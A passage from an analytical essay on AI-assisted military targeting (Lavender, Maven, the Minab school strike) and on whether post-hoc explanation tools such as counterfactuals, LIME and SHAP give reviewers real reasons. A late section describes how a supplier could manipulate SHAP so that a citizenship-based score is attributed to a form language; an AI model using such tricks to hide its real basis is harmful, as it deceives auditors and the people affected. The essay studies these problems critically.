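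| | Names on the list | Wrong names | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| After the check | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |

These numbers are invented, and the check would work better if more of the people listed by mistake were women. If half of them were, the officer would remove 50 names and the error rate would fall to 5.3 per cent. But he would still have checked only that each remaining person was male, as about half the population is, and he would know no more than before about why Lavender had picked them.

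This check would also often miss the mistakes B. described. He said most of them happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Other sources mentioned police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative. In many of these cases, an officer listening for a male voice would hear one and approve the target.

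### Why 90 per cent accuracy does not explain a single name

The military had some evidence that Lavender worked. Abraham's sources said that, before the military gave the general approval, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases.

Sampling is a sensible way to test a system, and several hundred names are enough for a decent estimate. If the staff checked 400 names and found 360 correct, the accuracy of the whole list would probably be between 87 and 93 per cent. This assumes that they could tell who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have made the same mistakes about who was using the phone.

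But an average can hide large differences. Suppose that a list of 1,000 names contains 500 with very high ratings, of which 490 are correct, and 500 just above the threshold, of which 410 are correct. The overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but almost one in five of the lower-rated names is a mistake. An officer who knows only the average would treat all 1,000 names alike.

Even if every name had the same 90 per cent chance of being correct, the officer would have no reason specific to any of them. If asked why the military bombed a particular man's house, he could answer that nine out of ten people on the list belonged to Hamas, but he would have to give the same answer about the one who did not. There may well be good evidence about the other nine, such as an intercepted order or an informant's report, but he has not seen it.

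The accuracy figure also applies only to the threshold used when the staff took the sample. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because their superiors were shouting for more. A lower threshold includes people who look less like known militants, so the share of mistakes would normally rise. B. recalled that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", and he thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

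A man could therefore become a target without any change in his data, because the military had lowered the threshold. B. knew why the military had lowered it, so unlike the reviewer in the benefits office, he could give at least part of the reason for the rule. He still could not explain why the man had that rating.

### The military's reply

The military rejects this account. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to independently examine whether each target is lawful. The IDF page adds that a person's presence in the database is never enough on its own, and that an authorised intelligence officer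 must approve the analyst's work before an operational commander decides whether to strike.

Analysts who follow these rules can do much better than B. An analyst who has read the intercepts and the informants' reports can say why she thinks a man belongs to Hamas. For the Gospel, the rules also require her to use the sources behind each suggestion to examine its basis. She would then know where the suggestion came from, but perhaps not how much weight the software gave each source. The page doesn't mention ratings in Lavender, so it doesn't describe how an analyst would explain one.

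The military's denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which a senior officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people. He may have been talking about a different tool. If so, the military could say which one it was and whether officers used its ratings in Gaza after October 2023.

Much of the reply also concerns what the rules say, while the officers describe what they did. A film about the killing of civilians in Gaza revived the dispute in September 2026, and its directors introduce it in Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists seven points from the military's response, several of which cite its "binding directives". Some officers could have approved a name in 20 seconds even if a directive forbade it. The military also says that AI has never "independently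 selected targets", which is arguably consistent with B.'s account, since a person approved every name.

The IDF objects that nobody can verify who the film's anonymous witnesses are or whether they served in the military, which is a fair reason for caution. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports another objection from a military official, who says that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees all worked in the first. They may well be wrong about how commanders approved strikes. But the intelligence work takes place in the first stage, so they had the best chance of learning why the software had picked somebody. If they did not know, it is hard to see how a commander could have found out later.

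Elliott suggests that both sides are partly right, because the military describes how it designed the process while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He cites the air force's announcement, early in the bombing, that it had hit 3,600 targets in 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any time and doubts that they could have reviewed so many targets properly.

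His explanation is plausible, but these figures do little to support it. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. The military had probably validated some of the targets before the war, as Elliott accepts. The 100 hours also ended more than a week before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Cox, a former military lawyer, adds in a comment on the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that scholars should treat reports from unnamed sources with great caution.

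### Records that could settle the dispute

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in a +972 commentary, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, that if officers approve targets in seconds, we learn very little from their signatures about who is being killed or why. He is right if the approvals really took seconds, and computer records might show whether they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

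Those records should look different depending on which account is right. If the military is right, its logs should show analysts opening the underlying intelligence, spending minutes or hours on each person and rejecting some men because the evidence was weak. The target files should also contain grounds written before the strike. If B.'s experience was typical, the logs should show long runs of approvals about 20 seconds apart, and nearly all the rejected names should belong to women. ProPublica used records of this kind to work out how long Cigna's doctors spent on each denial.

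Staffing records would also help. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, a few days' work for a small team. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for fifty analysts working 12 hours a day. A more careful review was therefore not obviously impossible, but the military would have needed to assign people to it.

None of these records would show why Lavender gave a particular man a rating of 90. To find out, an investigator would need the version of the model that rated him, the data it held about him and the threshold in force at the time. The threshold kept changing, and the IDF says it regularly updates the database. If nobody saved copies, even an investigator with full access today might be unable to work out why the man was on the list.

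## Does the law of war require the approver to know why a target was picked?

None of the main rules on choosing targets expressly requires commanders to know why software suggested a target. The rules do require them to find out what the target is and to weigh the harm an attack would do to civilians. It is less clear whether they can do that properly without knowing why the software suggested the target. An American strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a useful test because reporters have traced much of the error to an old database entry.

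### What a commander has to believe and check

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol. But the provisions on what counts as a target and how to verify it are widely accepted as customary law, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike.

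Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A former barracks that is now a clinic does not qualify. When in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the commander must presume it is civilian.

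Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander judges this from what he believes before the attack, so a mistake about what a building is used for also affects that judgment. If he thinks a school is an empty naval store, he will expect no civilian deaths and the strike will look proportionate.

Under the rule on precautions, people who plan or approve an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and must take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A platoon under fire can check very little, but a planner who selects a fixed building before a war begins can usually look at a recent photograph of it.

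The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the duty of distinction. Under Just Security's stricter analysis, a strike on a civilian building is a violation on its face, and a sincere but negligent belief may reduce the blame without making the strike lawful.

All of this concerns the commander's grounds for the decision. The reason for the software's output matters legally only if the commander needs it to gather or judge the evidence for that decision.

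### Verifying a target without the software's reasons

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders need to know why a target was picked. He thinks AI may become very good at telling military targets from civilian ones in simple cases. But civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and there is no agreed definition of direct participation. A commander has to make an honest judgement from all the facts available, and that is hard without knowing which facts the system relied on.

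Sullivan is more worried about proportionality. Military advantage changes as the war proceeds, and Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible. If a system weighs military advantage against expected civilian harm, the commander may not know what value it gave to either. Sullivan also argues that it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.

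His wording is inconsistent on this last point. He writes that the duty "requires" understanding the basis for the recommendation, but then says only that verification is "difficult" without that understanding. The second claim is weaker and much easier to defend.

Suppose software suggests a warehouse as a target and gives no reason. An analyst watches the warehouse by drone for two days and sees soldiers unloading rockets. This independent evidence can satisfy the duty to verify. Similarly, undeclared earnings gave the benefits reviewer good grounds, regardless of what had caused the flag.

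If the software picked a warehouse because of an intercepted call about a delivery next week, the approver will see an ordinary warehouse, and she won't know when to look again unless she knows about the call. The source of a suggestion is often the best guide to checking it. If a system can show that source in a few seconds, looking at it is feasible, so the duty to do "everything feasible" arguably includes it.

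Independent evidence is also harder to find about people than about buildings. A drone can film rockets but not a person's membership of an armed group, and the phone records that might show membership may be the same ones the software has already used, as may have happened with Lavender. Sullivan's argument is strongest when the target is a person, and for systems that estimate civilian harm. A commander can make only limited use of an estimate of four deaths without knowing whether it includes the house next door.

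One possible reply is that armies have always used equipment they don't fully understand. Few commanders could explain how a missile's guidance works, but they know from tests how often it misses and in what conditions. On this view, predictable behaviour and a well-trained team matter more than explanations. The political declaration on military AI that the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023 is closer to this position. It calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but does not mention explainability. Sullivan regards the omission as a retreat, because NATO's first AI strategy had made explainability a core principle.

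Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, also puts more weight on results. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can produce the same errors faster.

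A commander can use tests and follow-up checks to judge how far to trust a system in general. They are weaker evidence about a single target, as the 90 per cent figure for Lavender showed. A test that uses accurate records also won't show what happens when the records are wrong.

### How a school in Minab became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. American cruise missiles hit the school during morning lessons on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Just Security reports three missiles, while a UN fact-finding mission counted two.

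Counts of the dead differ too. Just Security reports that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and a separate UN letter in July cited information about at least 168 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor put the number at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

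The school building had once been part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. Reuters found that the school's website had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by The Business Standard). But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American database of potential targets, still labelled the building as part of the base.

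One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

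The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, although a government watchdog pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem also predates military AI. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

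Old data may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery of the site. Pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the fence, the new entrances and the sports field. Either the planners used older pictures, or nobody carefully compared the pictures with the label.

### The human checks

Officers should have caught the mistake under American targeting procedure, which requires them to confirm that a site is a lawful target and review intelligence from all available sources before it goes on a strike list. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created coordinates from the DIA's entry without checking that it was up to date.

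Military lawyers also take part at each level of command, but if an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander all rely on the same entry, their three approvals amount to one check. A lawyer who starts from that entry will apply the law correctly when she concludes that a naval facility is a lawful target.

A further procedure, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence itself, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone vetted this one. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. According to EconoTimes, a Bloomberg investigation linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

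These gaps partly support the view that trained teams matter more than explanations. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

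Some commanders may have been warned directly. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the story, but O'Connor also mentions ignored warnings among the causes that US officials gave to several news organisations.

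### What part AI played

The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources in one display and helps produce target lists. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours of the war. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

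Other officials have said that an AI system is unlikely to have caused the error. These accounts are compatible because the false label existed long before anyone used Maven to plan this war, and Maven could have passed it on. Just Security's analysis suggests that software may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". That may have happened, but confirming it would require records of what the officers saw on their screens.

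The Decoder also cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not show that Claude picked the school. TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* includes questions from Democrats in Congress about whether Maven identified the school and, if so, whether a person verified the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this does not show what the human checked.

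The Pentagon has released very little. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that its inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not published them. Much of what we know therefore comes from leaks and satellite pictures, and the official findings could change the account.

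### The history behind a database entry

If Maven had faithfully explained its recommendation to the approver, the explanation might have been that the site was on the official list as an IRGC naval facility and lay beside other naval targets. That could have been accurate, but it would have made him more confident in a mistake.

Much of the reason this building was targeted lay in the history of the data. The building had belonged to the base, and someone had labelled it correctly at the time. The Iranians later turned it into a school, but an analyst's note about the change stayed in a separate tool. An explanation of the model would start from the label and omit this history. The final approver also had no obvious way to learn it, unless he asked who had last checked the entry and what they had looked at.

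Sullivan wants the commander to know both what information led to a recommendation and how the system weighed it. In Minab, the source and date of the information would have been very useful, because a planner who saw that nobody had confirmed the label since, say, 2013 would have had a good reason to order a new picture. But knowing that Maven gave the label more weight than the distance to the nearest pier would hardly have helped him.

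An officer who saw a school with a playground in the new picture could have removed the school from the target list without knowing anything about Maven. The law required somebody to make that kind of check. Just Security's analysis concludes that failing to verify an old entry for a fixed, easily observed site was a separate violation from striking a civilian building.

Planners can't trace the full history of every entry, and the law doesn't require them to. But recording a date and a source for each label would take little work compared with interpreting a complex model, and so would an automatic check against public maps, which some targeting experts proposed to the Los Angeles Times. If CNN's report is right, however, commanders went ahead despite warnings about old data, so showing them the history would help only if they had to act on it.

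### Project Maven's record in Somalia

Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, examines an earlier stage of the programme. The Intercept also published the study, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

The Pentagon's Project Maven began with computer vision software that recognises people and vehicles in images such as drone footage. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the programme the study draws on. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from the first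 two rows.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the higher death rate. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

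However, Maven's effect is very hard to separate from that of policy. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Those looser rules alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike. They also began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

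The counts are uncertain as well. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action has killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed reporting. The US military confirms five deaths. The study counts at least 104 in its two periods alone, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes allegations with weaker support.

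Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they don't show that Maven made things worse either. It might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. According to Manson, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. But the developers had first trained them on footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there.

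A 2019 strike in Syria shows how little a detection can explain. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Even if the commander had known that Maven detected the vehicle because it looked like a vehicle, he would still have needed another reason to think the people inside were fighters.

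A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not know. A spokesperson said that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is true, an investigator may be unable to establish whether software picked a target, let alone why.

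## Can explanation software give the reviewer the system's reasons?

An organisation that has kept its model and the data on a case can rerun the model with different inputs and see how the score changes. Explanation software automates this. Researchers call the results "post-hoc" explanations because a separate program works them out after the model has scored the case. The benefits reviewer could use such a program on the claim that scored 0.90. It would give her true statements about the score, but which ones would depend on how someone had set it up, and none would tell her whether the claim was irregular.

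To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only two facts: whether the claimant recently moved house and whether he revised his income estimate.

| Recent house move | Revised income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

Neither fact matters much by itself, but together they take the score past the threshold of 0.80. This model has only two yes-or-no inputs, so the office could give the reviewer this table. A model with 20 such inputs would need a table of more than a million rows, so the software has to summarise.

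### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The software searches for a small change that takes the case across the threshold. This claim would have scored 0.20 without the move and 0.30 without the revised income, so removing either one would have kept it below the threshold of 0.80.

The reviewer could therefore tell the claimant that the system would not have flagged him if he had stayed at his old address, or that it would not have flagged him if he had left his income estimate alone. Both statements are true, but if she gives him only one, he will probably take it for the whole reason.

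Programs usually aim for the smallest change, which requires some way of comparing a change of address with a change of income. There is no natural unit for this, so somebody has to choose one. The programs also rely on search methods that may miss the smallest change, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, or LIME, replaces the model with a simpler formula that behaves similarly for cases like the one in question. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. The program creates many altered versions of the case, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the versions that are closest to the original. It then looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

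L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g matches the model f, π gives closer cases more weight, and Ω penalizes complicated formulas. The formula g is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

The benefits claim has only four versions to try. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 0.45 to the move and 0.35 to the revision. The claim's total is then 0.775, so this formula would not have flagged the claim it is supposed to explain. If each altered fact halves a version's weight, the move gets 0.53, the revision gets 0.43, and the total rises to 0.84. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, point out that mathematics alone cannot settle how to measure closeness or complexity.

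### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a form of feature attribution, meaning that it divides a score among the inputs. It uses the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for sharing a game's winnings among cooperating players. The program starts from a comparison score, adds the claimant's facts one at a time and records how much each one raises the score. Because these amounts depend on the order in which the facts are added, the program averages them over every possible order.

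A claim with neither fact scores 0.10, and one with both scores 0.90. If the move comes first, it adds 0.20 and the revision then adds 0.60. If the revision comes first, it adds only 0.10 and the move then adds 0.70. On average, the move adds 0.45 and the revision adds 0.35, which together make up the 0.80 difference.

The general formula for the share of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

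There are d inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep this claimant's values and the rest take their values from the comparison cases. The second bracket is the change in that average when j also keeps this claimant's value. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, the first bracket is always one half.

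The explanation depends heavily on the comparison cases. If everyone in the comparison group revised their income but did not move, the starting score is 0.20, and the software attributes the whole difference of 0.70 to the move and none to the revision.

### Why the same score has several explanations

| Question about the score | House move | Income revision |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it fall without this fact alone? | 0.70 | 0.60 |
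| What is this fact's Shapley value, compared with a claim that has neither? | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| What is it, compared with people who all revised their income? | 0.70 | 0 |
| What is it, compared with people who all moved? | 0 | 0.60 |

Each row is the correct answer to a different question. The move adds 0.20 by itself, the revision adds 0.10, and the combination adds another 0.50. Removing one fact at a time counts that 0.50 twice, so the two drops total 1.30, although the claim is only 0.80 above the starting score. The Shapley calculation splits the 0.50 equally between the two facts. If everyone in the comparison group revised their income, the revision can't explain why this claimant scored higher than they did.

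Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a simulation of a lender that must explain its refusals. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of his revolving credit, such as credit cards. When he was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, his late payments counted most against him. When he was compared with people who had passed with more similar payment histories and average credit use of 27 per cent, his credit use counted most, although neither his record nor the model had changed. The official interpretations of Regulation B, an American rule on credit, describe more than one acceptable comparison group, so a lender has some freedom over which reason comes first.

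None of these numbers shows that the benefits claim is irregular. An honest claimant and one who is hiding earnings get the same score and the same explanations if both have moved house and revised their income.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a similar argument about lending in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That looks like a mistake, and the model may well be wrong about a similar applicant, but it could still be right about her. They think a lender should reverse its decision if its data on her are wrong, if it has overlooked a fact that outweighs the rest, or if equally good models disagree about her.

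The benefits reviewer can look for wrong data and overlooked facts in the claim file without explanation software, but the software could save her time. If it attributes the decision mostly to a house move, and the claimant has lived at one address for ten years, she knows which record to correct.

### What studies have found about reliability

Explanation methods also disagree outside invented examples. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 per cent said they ran into this in their daily work, and they had no principled way of choosing between the explanations.

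More recent work has found differences within a single method. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input. None did best on every measure. Versions that gave most of the credit to a few inputs were easier to summarise, but their results changed more after small changes to a case. The explanations also made fraud analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

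*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far in arguing that this kind of instability is unavoidable when a simple model stands in for a complex one, and that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. The Shapley values for the benefits claim are calculated directly from the model's own four scores, and two methods can disagree because they answer different questions. Even so, when several explanations are correct, an office can choose the least embarrassing one.

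A more serious problem is that people draw conclusions that the attributions don't support. Suppose the only input is the size of the income revision, and the average score across all claims is 0.30. A claimant who revised his income by £2,000 scores 0.90, so the revision gets a Shapley value of 0.60. He might conclude that a larger revision would have scored higher. But the model may give a £3,000 revision only 0.50, perhaps because most people in the past records with changes that large had lost their jobs. The attribution measures the difference between his score and the average, not how his score would change if the revision were larger or smaller.

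*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, two models can have the same attribution for a case even though raising an input would raise the score in one and lower it in the other. Somebody who sees only the attribution cannot do better than guess which model she has. SHAP is both complete and linear. Complete means that the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the score and the comparison score. Linear means that if a model merely adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

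The theorem concerns the worst case and requires a model flexible enough to take such shapes, so it does not apply to a plain weighted sum. But Bilodeau and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks they trained on standard datasets, where SHAP was close to random guessing at showing whether raising an input would raise the output. On simple tables of data, LIME and other local methods sometimes did better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered cases. The benefits reviewer would then ask a counterfactual question, namely what the claim would have scored without the move.

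Even a correct counterfactual may reveal little about how the model treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might score other cases. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the number of questions in a row. SHAP uses only the overall average and cases that share at least one exact value with the claimant, and a deep enough tree can treat everyone else in any way. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a fixed limit. The same is true of a counterfactual that is just some nearby case with a different result.

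No agency uses a tree of unlimited depth, so the proof can't show how misleading a particular agency's explanations are. In practice, it means the reviewer needs to know something about how complex or stable the model is before she generalises from one case. If a neighbour has also moved and revised his income, but has three children and a different landlord, she should not assume that he would score 0.90 too.

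Explanations of simple models can also mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which SHAP scores are misleading about which inputs matter. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that dividing credit among single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that crediting whole groups can work. In the benefits claim, the software could similarly report 0.20 for the move, 0.10 for the revision and 0.50 for having both, which is more useful than dividing the credit into 0.45 and 0.35.

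### How an explanation can hide a model's real basis

All this assumes that whoever supplies the explanation is honest. Günther and colleagues cite several studies since 2020 in which researchers manipulated explanation programs, as well as work showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. One of their own proofs shows how a supplier could manipulate SHAP. The common form of SHAP mixes the claimant's values with other people's, so it scores combinations that may never occur in real life. A supplier can manipulate the explanation by changing the model's scores for those combinations, without changing any real decision.

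Suppose a benefits model gives a score of 0.90 to foreign citizens and 0.10 to Dutch citizens. In the office's records, every foreign citizen used the English form and every Dutch citizen used the Dutch one. The supplier could change the model to give 0.10 to a foreign citizen with a Dutch form and 0.90 to a Dutch citizen with an English form. The office would still flag the same people. But when SHAP compares a foreign claimant with a Dutch citizen who used the Dutch form, it would now attribute the whole 0.80 difference in their scores to the form and none of it to citizenship.

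A reviewer who trusted this explanation would tell the claimant that his form had raised his score. Some versions of Shapley values would prevent this trick by using only realistic combinations of inputs, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that these versions are hard to estimate when there are many inputs.

### Are post-hoc explanations "fool's gold"?

Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and compare the software that produces them to a court clerk. A prisoner who has been refused parole asks the clerk why. The clerk doesn't know what the judge was thinking, but he looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone the judge released had earned a high school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he needed one. If they had all been wearing blue T-shirts, the clerk could have found that pattern just as easily.

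This comparison is unfair to some of the software. The clerk has only the judge's past decisions, whereas a program can rerun the model on the same case with one fact changed. If the clerk could have the judge decide the case again with only the diploma changed, and she granted parole, he would know that the diploma made a difference. Babic and Cohen aim their criticism at LIME and similar methods, and they accept that letting people run a model themselves can have limited benefits.

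Their charge fits LIME better. They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their college grades and admissions test scores. A simple formula matches the network well for average applicants but badly for the strongest ones. An applicant with a test score of 175 might conclude from the formula that she needs an average grade of 3.0, when the network would require 3.4. LIME could fit a new formula around her own case, but Babic and Cohen object that the school would then be giving applicants contradictory explanations. This objection is weaker, because if the network treats grades differently at different test scores, accurate explanations should differ too. The school would mislead people only if it presented one applicant's formula as its general rule.

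The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks that a bank refusing a loan can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if that was not its actual reason. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the one that made the difference. Like the comparison with judges' opinions, Hadfield's argument suits the final decision on a claim, but not the decision to investigate.

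Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to a broader version of the criticism. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn much from simplified models that are strictly false. In one experiment they cite, post-hoc explanations helped people predict better how a model's output would change. Like Huq, they also point out that people rely on human experts even though the experts' reasoning is hard to inspect.

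An explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole model. Rudin's argument also seems to overlook that a short statement can be exactly true of part of a model. "Without the house move, this claim would have scored 0.20" is completely faithful and much shorter than the model. But the defence of simplified explanations in medicine depends partly on results, such as whether they help a doctor spot a tumour. An explanation to a benefits claimant should also tell him what happened to his claim, and an approximation can be plausible and help the reviewer but still be wrong about that.

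Whether the reviewer's explanation is misleading therefore depends a good deal on her wording. If the software has run the model on the same claim without the move, she can safely say what the score would have been. If she says that the system flagged the claimant because he moved, she leaves out the revision and its combination with the move.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. For the benefits claim, a readable model could be a single line: start at 0.10, add 0.20 for a recent move, add 0.10 for a revised income, and add another 0.50 if both apply. The reviewer could do the sum herself and wouldn't need a separate program to approximate the model.

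The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. In Babic and Cohen's hypothetical law school, a simple formula misjudges nine of 150 applicants and the neural network misjudges six. They want organisations to face this loss of accuracy openly. The loss may be small for administrative records. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) used Swiss data to predict long-term unemployment, and an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable model, did nearly as well as the best opaque ones. A system that searches satellite images for tunnels, as the Gospel reportedly does, is a harder case because its inputs are pixels, and no single pixel means much.

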